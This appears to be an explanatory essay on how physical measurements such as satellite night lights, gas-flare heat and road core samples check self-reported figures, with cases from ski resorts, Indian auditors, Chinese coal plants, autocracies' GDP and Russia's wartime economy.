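# Independent physical measurement as a check on self-reported performance figures

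## What makes a measurement independent of the report it checks

Governments, companies and carmakers self-report many of the figures by which others judge them, such as economic growth, gas emissions and fuel consumption. An independent measurement checks one of these figures from outside, usually by reading a physical trace such as light, heat or the gas in an air sample. To be independent, the measurement must not draw on the figure it checks, and the party being judged must be unable to manipulate the result. Many measurements called independent fall short of this, some of them badly.

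Ski resorts, for example, publish a snow report about once a day, which skiers use to decide where to go. *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2016) compared these reports from four American seasons, 2004–05 to 2007–08, with government figures for the same 24 hours. The resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches of new snow, while government weather stations in the area recorded 1.08 inches. A National Weather Service model, which combines satellite, aircraft and ground readings, estimated 1.22 inches. This was still less than the resorts reported, even though the study favoured them by using the highest of 25 model values around each mountain.

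### Why a physical trace helps

Fresh snow helps ski resorts sell lift tickets, and they can easily exaggerate how much has fallen. Resort employees measure the snow and phone or radio the result to the marketing department, which writes the report. Without making up a measurement, someone along the way can round 1.4 inches up to 2, or relay the summit reading instead of a lower one from mid-mountain.

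A physical trace is usually harder to change than a number in a report, and sometimes the easiest way to produce a convincing one is to do the job properly. The economist Benjamin Olken relied on this in *Monitoring Corruption*, a study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. A village can write any quantity of materials into its accounts, but that doesn't change how much is in the road. Olken's engineers took core samples from the finished roads, worked out what each road should have cost, and compared that with the village's expenditure report item by item. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, they also built their own model roads for calibration, which means using cases where the quantity of interest is known to establish how a signal translates into it. Their benchmark therefore didn't depend on the villages' accounts. When the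 government announced that an audit was certain, up from a 4 percent chance, missing expenditures fell by about 8 percentage points.

"The atmosphere doesn't lie," the Harvard atmospheric chemist Daniel Jacob told a workshop on methane regulation, according to the Salata Institute's *How Regulators Use Satellite Images of Methane*. That seems right about the atmosphere, but the figures derived from it can still be wrong, because they also depend on people, instruments and assumptions.

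### Four ways independence fails

The measurer may have a stake in the result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit yearly readings from private auditors, whom the plants ordinarily choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had a technical agency repeat the readings unannounced. Under these ordinary rules, 29 percent of audit reports wrongly put a reading below the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit when the true share was 59 percent. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably never took them.

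The same experiment, which covered 473 plants, shows that the auditors' stake in the results was distorting their reports. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had the agency recheck a random fifth of their readings. In the second year they also tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the plants began to pollute less. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so it is unlikely that the improvement came only from honest auditors replacing crooked ones. The changes were tested as a package, so nobody can say which mattered most.

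Independence also fails when the party being checked can reach the sensor or knows when it is in use. Coal plants in China have the monitors in their own chimneys. Where the limits were toughest, those monitors recorded a steep fall in sulphur dioxide that a NASA satellite did not detect. Knowing when a test is happening can be enough. Some diesel cars carried defeat devices that made their emission controls less effective outside the official test.

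A subtler problem arises when a measurement depends on the report it is meant to check. For example, the World Bank estimates gas flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at oil fields, from satellite readings of heat, and its *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) is described as "independent". But the heat readings have to be converted into cubic metres of gas. The World Bank's *Global Gas Flaring Data* explains that until recently analysts did this with country-level data from the supplier Cedigaz, which included volumes that countries had reported. The new conversion instead uses 36 test flares in Tulsa, Oklahoma, with accurately metered gas, according to the slides of the World Bank's *Updating the Global Gas Flaring Tracker and Data Methodology* (2026). The global trend hardly changed, but the nine largest flaring countries' share of the 2024 total rose from 76 to 83 percent, because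 the old conversion had tended to underestimate large flares and overestimate small ones.

Calibrating satellite estimates against reports pooled from many countries can hide a bias that the reports share. If only one country reports half of what it flares, the fitted line moves little and that country still stands out. But if every country reports 60 percent of what it flares, the line absorbs the bias and the satellite estimates match the reports. Reports can also enter through a machine-learning model's training data or through a prior, the starting estimate that a model corrects using observations. Some satellite methane estimates, for example, start from countries' own submissions to the United Nations.

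Lastly, both sides can share the same error. Oil companies and American regulators assumed that flares are always lit and destroy 98 percent of the methane that reaches them. A regulator who used that factor to check a company's emissions would have reached the company's answer in good faith, and both would have been wrong. The University of Michigan's *Flaring allows more methane into the atmosphere than we thought* (2022) describes 13 flights downwind of flares in Texas and North Dakota, on which researchers compared the carbon dioxide with the methane in the plumes. A flare that works well leaves a lot of carbon dioxide and little methane. Allowing for the 3 to 5 percent of the time that flares were unlit, they destroyed about 91 percent of the methane. That raises the share that escapes from 2 percent to about 9, and the researchers' total for the United States was five times higher than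 the earlier figure. According to the University of Michigan's *Fugitive Emissions from Flaring*, neither assumption was based on real-world observation.

### The weight on the report

A little arithmetic shows how much borrowing costs. Call the self-reported figure R and the pure sensor estimate S. Let w, the weight on the report, be the share of the published measurement M that comes from the report, anywhere from 0 to 1. Then

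M = (1 − w)S + wR

and subtracting M from R gives

R − M = (1 − w)(R − S).

So a reader who compares the report with the measurement finds only a fraction 1 − w of the real disagreement. Suppose the true value is 100, the judged party reports 60, and the sensor alone would give exactly 100. With w = 0.25 the published measurement is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90. A gap of 40 now looks like a gap of 30. Other weights give:

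| Weight on the report (w) | Published measurement (M) | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 90 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 4 |
| 1 | 60 | 0 |

Anyone who knows w can calculate S = (M − wR)/(1 − w), which in the worked case is (90 − 15)/0.75 = 100. Dividing by 1 − w also magnifies any error in M, by a third at w = 0.25 and tenfold at w = 0.9. At w = 1, M equals R regardless of S, so S can't be recovered and the perfect agreement in the bottom row is no evidence that the report is right.

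Weights near 1 do occur, as with methane from Indonesia's coal mines. Jacob, James East and colleagues estimated methane emissions for 161 countries by inversion, which works back from gas concentrations in the air to the emissions that caused them. They used the countries' UN reports as the prior. Indonesia is the world's second largest coal producer, but according to the Salata Institute's *Worldwide Inference of National Methane Emissions by Inversion of Satellite Observations* (2025), usable observations there were too sparse for the inversion to correct the country's low reported figure for coal methane.

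Analysts usually combine a self-reported figure with a physical measurement because the sensor is noisy and they want the best single estimate. If the two estimates have unrelated random errors, a weighted average that favors the more precise one is better than either alone. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) uses this reasoning to combine official GDP growth with growth predicted from lights at night, giving them roughly equal weights for countries with the worst national accounts. This is sensible for estimating growth, but it would be a poor test of a government's honesty, because equal weights halve any exaggeration in the official figure and because deliberate misreporting is not random error.

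The worked case also assumes that the sensor is exactly right. In practice, R − S equals the report's error minus the sensor's error, so a faulty sensor can produce a gap even when the report is honest. An error common to both cancels out. If all parties used the 98 percent assumption, any number of comparisons between them could therefore fail to reveal an error in it.

### Gaps, honest mistakes and intent

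It would often be unfair to treat a gap between a reported figure and an independent measurement as evidence of a lie. Nigeria's petroleum regulator used metered data to put the country's flaring in 2025 at 6.08 billion cubic metres, while the World Bank's satellite estimate was 6.6 billion. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the regulator attributed the difference to the two methods, which may well be right. An 8 percent gap between metered data and a satellite heat reading is not enough on its own to show whether the regulator's figure is wrong.

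Standard emission factors produce larger gaps without any dishonesty. Most countries' methane figures come from an emission inventory, in which officials count cows, barrels of oil and tonnes of trash and multiply by standard factors (Salata Institute, *New tool lets anyone audit a country's methane claims*, 2026). A generic factor can be far off for a particular country, in either direction. According to the Salata Institute, the global inversion estimated emissions more than 50 percent above the reported figures for 44 countries, and at least 23 percent below them for another quarter of countries. A country that wanted to look clean would have little reason to overstate its emissions, unless it wanted a high baseline for later cuts, so much of the discrepancy looks like bad bookkeeping. Gaps can also arise when the measurement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one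 of interest. Light at night is a proxy for economic output, but an economy can grow without producing more light.

The snow figures have an innocent explanation too. Developers build ski resorts where it snows a lot, and the matched weather stations in the western states were on average 52 miles away and 280 feet below the summit. Zitzewitz acknowledged this to the Associated Press (2010) but noted that the gap changed with the day of the week. Resorts reported 0.24 inches (about 22 percent) more new snow on weekend mornings than on weekdays, while the government model showed no significant difference. A good location cannot explain that. Most customers come on weekends, so exaggeration is plausibly most profitable then. The statistical evidence for the weekend effect alone is moderate (a p-value of 0.04), but other findings support it. Zinman and Zitzewitz found more exaggeration at resorts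 with expert terrain, whose customers probably care most about fresh snow, and less at resorts that offered a money-back guarantee.

Economists call this sort of work forensic economics. In *Forensic Economics*, Zitzewitz (2012) surveyed cases including teachers cheating on exams, road builders skimping on materials and violations of UN sanctions. A common strategy is to compare two sources that should agree and check whether any discrepancy matches someone's incentives.

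Chinese coal plants are a more serious case. In July 2014 the limit on sulphur dioxide for existing plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' monitors with satellite readings around relatively isolated plants. Under the milder limit, the monitors showed a fall of 32.5 log points and the satellite data showed a fall of 20.8. Under the toughest limit, the monitors showed a fall of 51 log points (about 40 percent), while the satellite data showed essentially no change. The sample in the tough regions was small, and the satellite figure is uncertain by around 20 points either way, so there may have been a modest real reduction. But if the two measures had differed in the same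 proportion as under the milder limit, the satellite data would have shown a fall of about 33 points, which is hard to reconcile with the result.

Other facts in the study also point towards intent. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than penalties for breaking the limit. In the tough regions, but not elsewhere, plants reported much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data. The researchers also looked for a rise in pollution from neighbouring factories that might have masked a real fall, and found none. It remains possible that plants shifted production to dirtier units without monitors, which would be a kind of gaming even though the chimney readings were true. Karplus and colleagues call manipulation plausible and "far from universal", which seems to be about as much as the data can support.

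The distribution of errors can also help distinguish false reports from honest mistakes. In Gujarat, the false readings clustered just below the legal limit, whereas honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the true value. But such evidence rarely shows who falsified the figures. Zinman and Zitzewitz could not tell whether the staff who measured the snow or the marketing staff had exaggerated the weekend snowfall.

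The independence of a published measurement depends on who can influence the result, and at which step between the sensor and the published number. With flaring, a satellite detects the heat, an analyst converts the heat into a volume of gas, and anyone estimating methane emissions then applies an assumed rate of burning to that volume. Under the old calibration, oil-producing countries could influence the conversion through the volumes they reported, without affecting the satellite's readings.

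## Night-time lights and the growth figures of autocracies

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and no instrument can measure it directly. Government statisticians calculate it from surveys, censuses and the records of banks, utilities and ministries. The government that employs them wants to report high growth, because voters, lenders and political rivals judge it by that figure.

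Satellites offer a check, since places get brighter at night as they get richer, and a finance ministry can't easily fake the lights of a whole country. But economists use official GDP figures to work out how much GDP goes with a given amount of light. Economists can therefore use lights fairly well to show that one group of governments exaggerates more than another, but not to detect an exaggeration that all governments share.

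### What the satellites record

The longest record of night-time lights comes from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), a series of US Air Force satellites. The Air Force wanted pictures of moonlit clouds for its weather forecasts, and city lights got into them by accident. At first the Air Force discarded the images at the end of each day, as Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson recount in *Night Lights in Economics* (2020).

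The digital archive begins in 1992. Henderson and colleagues describe how American government scientists turned nightly satellite passes into yearly maps. The scientists threw out observations affected by clouds, bright moonlight, late summer sunsets, auroras or forest fires, and averaged the rest, about 39 nights a year for a typical spot. Each map cell covers a little under a square kilometre at the equator and has a brightness value, a whole number from 0 (dark) to 63.

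The sensor was designed to observe clouds and is not well suited to measuring lights on the ground. At night, an amplifier boosts its signal about a million times. The amplifier's setting changes over the lunar month to keep clouds equally bright in the images, but the setting isn't recorded in the data, so the same street can have different readings from one week to the next. Readings also change as sensors age and differ between satellites. Economists deal with this by comparing countries within the same year, which cancels errors that brighten or dim the whole map equally, but not errors that affect some countries more than others.

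The scale also stops at 63, so a city centre that already has that score can't get any brighter in the data. Only 0.1 percent of cells worldwide reach the maximum, but the share is 1.58 percent in the Netherlands and almost zero in poor countries.

DMSP images are also blurred. Gibson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set up sodium lamps in dark wilderness as a single point of light. The light appeared in four to ten pixels of the DMSP image, on average 2.9 kilometres from its true position. In a comparison of 15 cities, DMSP overstated their area by an average of 77 percent. The overstatement is larger for small towns. Bagamoyo, in Tanzania, covered 55 square kilometres in the DMSP data but 11 in data from a newer sensor. Such errors would make a comparison of two neighbouring villages unreliable, but they matter much less for a national total, because most of the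 misplaced light still falls within the right country.

The newer sensor is the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), which has supplied data since April 2012. It was designed for research and keeps a resolution of about 740 metres across the whole image. But it passes over at around 1:30 in the morning, when most shops have shut, so its readings aren't directly comparable with the old sensor's. The main study of autocracies uses the old sensor and covers years up to 2013.

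### Why light tracks output

People need light for nearly everything they consume after dark, and they use more of it as they get richer. Between 1992 and 2008 South Korea's real GDP grew by 119 percent and its average brightness by 72 percent, while North Korea's brightness fell by 7.4 percent. In late 1998 someone accidentally found large deposits of sapphires and rubies near Ilakaka, a truck stop in southern Madagascar. Ilakaka had been dark on every earlier yearly map but lit up over the next five years. Brightness also responds to slumps, though less sharply. From 1997 to 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia's brightness fell by 6 percent and its GDP by 13 percent.

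Night-time light tracks economic output only loosely. An increase in steel production adds much more visible light than an increase in software production of the same value. Some light has little to do with general prosperity. Nearly all of Equatorial Guinea's comes from gas flares, so Henderson and colleagues left the country out of their analysis.

In data from 188 countries over 17 years, the estimated average elasticity of reported GDP with respect to night-time lights was 0.277, so a country whose lights grew by an extra 10 percent tended to report about 3 percent more GDP. Electricity consumption predicted GDP about equally well, but figures for it existed for only 61 percent of the observations.

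An elasticity of 0.3 looks low for something that is supposed to track output. The main reason is noise. Write y for true growth, x for the growth of lights and z for reported growth. Henderson and colleagues assume that

x = βy + error in the lights

z = y + error in the report

where β is the percentage by which light grows when true output grows by one percent. They put β at just over 1, so light does keep pace with output. But anyone checking a growth figure has to go the other way, from light to output, and the best slope for doing that is

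ψ = cov(x, z) / var(x) = s/β

The middle term is the covariance of lights growth with reported growth, divided by the variance of lights growth. The s on the right is the share of the variation in lights growth that comes from output. With ψ near 0.3 and β near 1, s is about 0.3. The other 70 percent comes from the sensor and from differences between countries in what is growing.

Night-time lights are a noisy measure for judging any one government. According to Brown University (2009), an early version of the study compared Myanmar's official growth rate of 8.6 percent a year with the 3.4 percent estimated from its lights. The Democratic Republic of Congo had a gap of nearly the same size in the other direction. Its economy officially shrank by 2.6 percent a year, while the estimate from its lights was growth of 2.4 percent. Few governments would invent a decline, so the Congolese gap may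 come from bad statistics, and Myanmar's might too, rather than from deliberate misreporting.

Growth statistics can be unreliable even when they are honest. Henderson and colleagues cite a comparison of two editions, published four years apart, of the Penn World Tables, a standard collection of national income data. Only five countries were among the ten slowest-growing in Africa in both editions.

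### Comparing the slopes of democracies and autocracies

The economist Luis Martinez dealt with the noise by comparing groups of countries. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) examines whether the same growth in lights goes with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. The sample covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The paper measures autocracy with an index from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties around the world.

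In outline, the regression is

ln(GDP) = a·ln(lights) + b·autocracy + c·(autocracy × ln(lights)) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect removes whatever stays constant within a country, such as a preference for brightly lit streets, and the year effect removes whatever changes everywhere at once, such as the satellite in use. The term with b allows reported GDP to be higher or lower under autocracy for a given amount of light. The coefficient of interest is c, because the elasticity of GDP to light in a country with autocracy score A is a + cA. A positive c means that the same percentage increase in light goes with a larger percentage increase in reported GDP in more autocratic countries.

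Exaggeration would raise a country's elasticity, which here is published growth divided by growth in lights. Suppose that in two countries lights grow by 10 percent and true economic growth is 3 percent. One government publishes 3 percent, which gives an elasticity of 0.3. The other multiplies its growth by 1.35 and publishes 4.05 percent, which gives an elasticity of 0.405. The second elasticity is 1.35 times the first, which matches the exaggeration.

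The calculation assumes that if no government manipulated its GDP figures, the relationship between light and GDP would not vary systematically with how democratic a country is. Economists call this an identifying assumption, and nearly every serious objection to the result is an objection to it.

Martinez found that the elasticity of reported GDP with respect to night-time lights rises as a country's Freedom House score worsens. An automated replication page, *Martinez (2022)*, lists the published coefficient as 0.022 per point on the index and gives 0.0216 from a rerun of the regression on the article's data. The best and worst scores are six points apart, so the elasticity is about 0.13 higher at the worst score than at the best.

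Martinez concludes from such differences that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. That is 35 percent of the growth rate, so a true 2 percent becomes a reported 2.7. After 21 years at those rates, the economy on paper would be about 15 percent bigger than the real one. By official figures, only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies between 1992 and 2013 were democracies. After adjusting for the overstatement, there were ten, Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022).

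The estimate has changed over the years. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, an April 2018 draft covering 179 countries up to 2008, put the inflation factor for the most authoritarian regimes at between 1.15 and 1.3. The direction has stayed the same, but the size seems to depend a fair amount on the sample and the method, so it would be unwise to treat the 35 percent as exact.

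### Signs of intent

A steeper slope shows that autocracies are different, but not that anyone falsified the figures. The ski resorts' exaggeration was visible in the extra snow they reported at weekends, and the 2018 draft tests for a similar pattern, a gap that widens when there is more to gain from exaggerating.

The gap widened in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Martinez sensibly identified the weak years from the lights, because using reported GDP would have let governments suspected of misreporting it influence which years counted as weak.

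Eligibility for foreign aid provides another test. The International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that helps the poorest countries, uses an income threshold to decide who gets its grants and low-interest loans. A government below the threshold has a reason to look poor, which disappears once it has crossed and lost the aid. Among countries that started out eligible, the autocracy gap appeared only after they had crossed. This is evidence against the view that the gap comes from the way autocracies use light, since a country's use of light doesn't change when it stops qualifying for a loan. The test has a weakness, because national income is itself self-reported. The draft cites evidence that some aid-dependent countries manipulate it around the threshold, so governments may partly choose when to cross.

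Outsiders can also check some components of GDP. One country's exports are another country's imports, and household surveys give a separate estimate of private consumption. Investment and government spending rest on the government's own estimates. Martinez found the autocracy gap in investment and government spending, but not in private consumption, exports or imports. This pattern is probably the study's best evidence that the overstatement is deliberate. Errors from incompetence should fall in both directions, though they might be larger where statisticians have no outside data.

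Institutions also seemed to matter. The gap was larger in countries without an elected legislature or executive, and in those without a national constitutional court. It did not shrink when agencies revised their figures in later years, although it might have if hasty first estimates had caused it. The gap was absent among countries that subscribe to the Special Data Dissemination Standard, a set of International Monetary Fund rules on the quality and availability of official statistics. The rules may restrain governments, or governments with something to hide may choose not to subscribe.

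The published article keeps the general finding that the gap is greater where the incentive to exaggerate is stronger or the constraints are weaker. In the 2022 interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez repeated that the exaggeration is concentrated in two parts of GDP, public investment and direct government consumption. The specific results given here on elections, weak years and the aid threshold come from the draft, which used a smaller sample, and deserve somewhat less confidence.

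### Innocent reasons for a steeper slope

Wealth could explain the gap between autocracies and democracies, since most rich countries are democracies and light may relate to output differently in rich countries. When Henderson and colleagues pooled high-income countries with poorer ones, the elasticity was 0.32 overall and lower by 0.14 for the rich group. That difference was no larger than its standard error, so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, it is big enough to produce a similar gap without any lying. The 2018 draft reports that differences in initial income and level of development don't drive the result.

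Saturation should work in the opposite direction. If the old sensor can't register any more light from the centre of Amsterdam, a given increase in recorded light goes with more GDP growth, and the Dutch slope gets steeper. This flaw would therefore tend to hide exaggeration by autocracies.

A broader criticism is that the relationship between light and growth has no single slope. Roger (2018), in *Blinded by the Light?*, found that it varies substantially from country to country and proposed using machine learning to work out why. This is a serious problem for anyone correcting a particular country's figures. It is less serious for Martinez, who can tolerate national differences that are unrelated to autocracy because they add noise to both groups.

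Differences between countries can distort the comparison when they correlate with regime type. Suppose elected governments need rural votes and therefore run power lines to poor villages sooner. Light would then grow faster for the same GDP growth, and democracies would have the flatter slope even if every government reported honestly. Martinez found that access to electricity could not explain the gap. Neither could urbanisation, the mix of industries, the spatial concentration of the economy, a country's location, its statistical capacity or changes of satellite. These checks are extensive, but they can only cover differences that somebody has measured.

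Some of the gap could also arise without exaggeration, because the slope ψ = s/β depends on s, the share of the variation in lights that comes from output, and s is larger where output itself varies more. If β = 1, true growth has a variance of 3 and the noise in the lights has a variance of 7, then s = 3/10 and the slope is 0.3. If the variance of true growth rises to 4.8 and the noise stays the same, the slope becomes 4.8/11.8, or about 0.41, which is more than a third steeper. Growth may well be more erratic under autocracy, which would have this effect. Noisier readings over northern democracies, due to auroras and long summer evenings, could also contribute to the gap. Controls for a country's location should help with the auroras. The aid result is the better evidence against the erratic-growth explanation, since it's hard to see why an economy should become more erratic just when its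 aid runs out.

Some researchers doubt that the older lights data can track change over time at all. Gibson and colleagues report that the economists Xi Chen and William Nordhaus, who studied the same data, found it likely to add value only for the countries with the worst statistical systems, which hold under 9 percent of the world's people. Chen and Nordhaus also judged the data far less useful for tracking places over time than for comparing places with each other. This matters because Martinez's evidence consists of changes over time within countries. With some 4,000 country-years, he can average away much of the random noise and say something about autocracies as a group, but very little about a particular autocracy in a particular year.

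### The dispute over Chinese growth

China is the autocracy whose figures matter most, and economists disagree even about whether they are too high or too low. The 2018 draft lists several who think that official growth figures have been systematically too high, and others who found no sign of manipulation or think that the figures may have been too low. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2017) are in the last group. They used night lights to decide how much weight to give to other Chinese indicators, such as electricity use and rail freight, and concluded that the economy may have been growing faster than the government reported.

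Martinez replies that several of his results suggest China has substantially exaggerated its growth. Every source he consulted rates China as highly authoritarian, and it belongs to two groups, civilian dictatorships and countries with a communist regime, in which reported GDP rises especially steeply with night-time light. His correction lowers China's total growth over the sample period from above 1.2 log points to slightly less than 0.9. The reported figures show the economy more than tripling, while the corrected ones show it growing to about two and a half times its starting size.

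This reply is weaker than it looks. Much of the case against China rests on its membership of groups that exaggerate on average, which doesn't show that China itself does. Provincial officials exaggerate the growth they report to the national government, according to research that the draft cites, and the draft treats this bottom-up system as a Chinese exception. Beijing could in principle receive inflated figures as well as produce them, and if national statisticians discount what the provinces send, the final number could be too high or too low. Clark and his co-authors at least used evidence specific to China, but their method takes electricity and freight figures from Chinese sources and assumes a stable relationship between light and output, so it isn't decisive either. On present evidence, it seems fair to believe that autocracies exaggerate on average and to remain unsure about China.

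### What the lights borrow from the reports

*From wealth to health* (2005), an early study that used night-time lights to estimate income per head, called them an independent measure because they involve "zero reliance on national reporting data". This is true of the light itself, but the GDP estimates that economists make from it do rely on such data. For gas flares, analysts could calibrate the satellite readings against metered gas in Oklahoma, which gave them ground truth, meaning cases where the true value is known by other means. Economists have no ground truth for GDP because they cannot meter the output of an economy.

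Henderson and colleagues noticed the problem and argued that it does no harm, which is true for honest mistakes. Random errors in reported GDP that are unrelated to true growth and to the noise in the lights drop out of the covariance, so they do not bias the slope. The paper's data support this, since 30 countries with very poor statistics had about the same slope as the other low- and middle-income countries in the sample.

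Exaggeration doesn't drop out of the covariance with lights. If governments report (1 + m)y instead of true growth y, the covariance and the slope are both too large by a factor of 1 + m. If every government overstated its growth by 35 percent, economists would fit a slope of 0.405 where the true one was 0.3, and growth predicted from lights would on average agree with the false reports.

Martinez avoids part of this problem by treating democracies as the honest baseline, so his 35 percent measures how much autocracies overstate growth relative to democracies. If democracies overstated growth by 5 percent, autocracies would be overstating it by about 42 percent (1.35 × 1.05). He claims only that a free press and an independent legislature keep democratic governments' temptation to exaggerate in check. That seems reasonable, but it can't be confirmed with data on night-time lights.

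Published series of "revised" GDP rely far more on official figures. *Global 1 km × 1 km gridded revised real gross domestic product* (2022) combines official growth with growth in lights for every square kilometre. Official growth has a weight of 0.94 in developed countries and 0.66 in developing ones. The remaining weight goes to growth in lights, converted using an elasticity of 0.45 that itself comes from a regression on GDP. Where the map showed no light in the previous year, the series uses only the official national growth rate.

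Averaging official growth figures with estimates from lights is defensible for filling in a map, and the weights reflect a view about which countries have better statistics. But the average would be nearly useless as a test of honesty, because it includes the official figure being tested. If a developing country reports 2.7 percent growth when its lights alone would give 2 percent, the revised figure is 0.66 × 2.7 + 0.34 × 2, or about 2.46 percent. The gap between the official and revised figures is only 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points between the official figure and the estimate from lights alone.

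## Russia after 2022: different answers from the same lights

In May 2026 Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, wrote in an opinion piece in *The New York Times* that Russia's economy had shrunk by around 8 percent between 2020 and 2024, judging by its lights at night. Moscow claims growth of around 13 percent. If her figure is right, Russia has exaggerated far more than autocracies usually do. Martinez's average correction, which divides reported growth by 1.35, would only lower 13 percent to about 9.6, and it can never turn positive growth into a contraction.

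Economists who studied Russia's lights after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 got milder answers. *Shedding light on the Russia-Ukraine War* (Hande, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) found virtually no change in Russia's total light between 2022 and 2025, while Ukraine's halved. *Russia's Wartime Economy* (Barbakadze, Fidrmuc and colleagues, 2026) found an overall slowdown, with the biggest losses in the west and north-west and relative improvement in the south. According to Executive Digest's *A economia russa parece resistir nos números* (2026), what appears to be the same study covered more than a thousand cities in NASA satellite images.

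| Reading | Period | Satellite data | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmer Stenergard | 2020 to 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | GDP down about 8% |
| Hande and colleagues | January 2022 to January 2025 | Probably VIIRS, corrected for clouds | Whole territory | Light virtually unchanged |
| Barbakadze and colleagues | Before and after February 2022 | Apparently NASA images | Cities | Slowdown, uneven by region |

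Malmer Stenergard did not name the satellite, the area or the elasticity behind the Swedish figure. No account of the method seems to be available in English, though one may exist in Swedish. The government had earlier commissioned a study of Russian statistics, *The Russian Economy in the Fog of War*, from the Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics, but it came out in September 2024 and so can't be the source of a figure for the whole of that year.

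### Slowdown, standstill or contraction

The two academic studies may not conflict. *Russia's Wartime Economy*, an earlier version of the city study by Hulényi, Barbakadze and colleagues, measured each city's year-on-year growth in light, month by month, before and after the invasion. Hande and colleagues compared levels of light. If a city's light had been growing by 3 percent a year and then stopped growing, the first method would show a slowdown and the second would show no change.

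The choice of years also matters. Russia's light reached a low in 2023 and then partly recovered, according to Hande and colleagues' summary of their work, *The economies of Russia and Ukraine in the war* (2025). Spotmedia's *How well Moscow is doing is visible at night. From satellite* reports that Sweden's finance minister, Elisabeth Svantesson, told a meeting in Davos that Moscow looked dimmer in a 2023 satellite image than in one from 2021. Her later image came from the year of that low. Two images of one city are also weak evidence, because fresh snow reflects street light upwards and thin cloud dims it.

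Malmer Stenergard's period starts in 2020, when the pandemic had depressed output. Official GDP ended up 7.3 percent above its 2021 level, according to *Russian GDP in Question* on the economics blog Econbrowser. That leaves about 5 percent growth for 2021, before the invasion. If this rebound was real, an 8 percent fall since 2020 means a fall of about 13 percent since 2021 (0.92/1.053 = 0.87). It's hard to see how an economy could shrink that much while its total light stayed flat. Sweden's analysts may have found that the rebound was fake too, or they may have used very different data.

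### Lights that change for other reasons

Governments and councils can reduce a country's lighting without making it poorer. France's lights have dimmed by 33 percent because many towns switch off their street lamps after midnight, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2026). VIIRS passes over after the lamps go off, so it records these towns at their darkest. Switching to white LEDs can have a similar effect, because they give off a good deal of blue light, which VIIRS does not detect. A street with new LEDs can appear dimmer in VIIRS data even if it looks just as bright to pedestrians. A Russian city that replaced its sodium lamps with LEDs during the war would therefore seem to have declined economically.

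War also makes night lights harder to interpret. Meduza's *Satellite images reveal Crimea's deepening energy crisis* (2026) reports that light in Russian-occupied Crimea had fallen to a fifth of its normal level by late June 2026 as Ukraine struck the power grid. The local authorities were also cutting street lighting to save electricity. Meduza's journalists warn that light doesn't track electricity use exactly, and that blacking out homes can reduce the light satellites detect by more than it reduces consumption. Armies can also make a place brighter. Up to January 2025, light in Crimea and the regions where the fighting was taking place had held up surprisingly well, and Hande and colleagues suspect that the lights of military supply lines made up for the destruction.

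Air strikes deep inside Russia have had a clear but local effect on light. *The Cost of Industrial Destruction* (Mikula and Sabatini, 2026) follows 29 large refineries, 22 of them hit by Ukrainian drones, from June 2022 to May 2026. It compares refineries after their first hit with those not yet hit or never hit. Light fell by about 30 percent between 500 metres and a kilometre from the refinery's centre and by 15 to 18 percent within five kilometres, while the effect at 25 kilometres was small. Fires briefly made the area brighter, so a reading taken just after a strike could be mistaken for growth. Mikula and Sabatini found no comparable fall in light near 106 other targets, such as military sites and power stations.

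Strikes on refineries probably explain little of the disagreement about national growth up to 2024, because Mikula and Sabatini count only 27 strikes by the end of that year, compared with 83 in 2025. Their study is still a good example of how to use night lights, because it compares similar places observed by the same satellite and its main result doesn't depend on converting light into GDP.

The regional findings share some of this strength because they also compare places with each other. Both research teams found that light declined near Russia's European borders. Hande and colleagues found that it fell by 10 to 59 percent in regions near Ukraine and grew by 8 to 19 percent in eastern regions. They also found that the centre of the country's light moved 245 kilometres east between January 2019 and January 2025. The evidence that Russia's economic activity has shifted eastwards is therefore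 better than the evidence for any national growth rate.

### Gas flares in Yamal-Nenets

The Yamal-Nenets region in the Arctic produces 90 percent of Russia's gas. Hande and colleagues found that the region's light grew substantially during the war, although national gas production reportedly fell. According to the Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics, data from state-controlled Gazprom show that its output fell 25 percent in the first half of 2023.

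In their summary, Hande and colleagues take the extra light as a sign of strong economic activity. They may be right, because the region has a large plant that liquefies gas for export by ship, and European purchases of Russian liquefied gas surged after 2022. Parts of the local economy could therefore have grown while Gazprom piped far less gas. Alternatively, the reported fall in output could be wrong.

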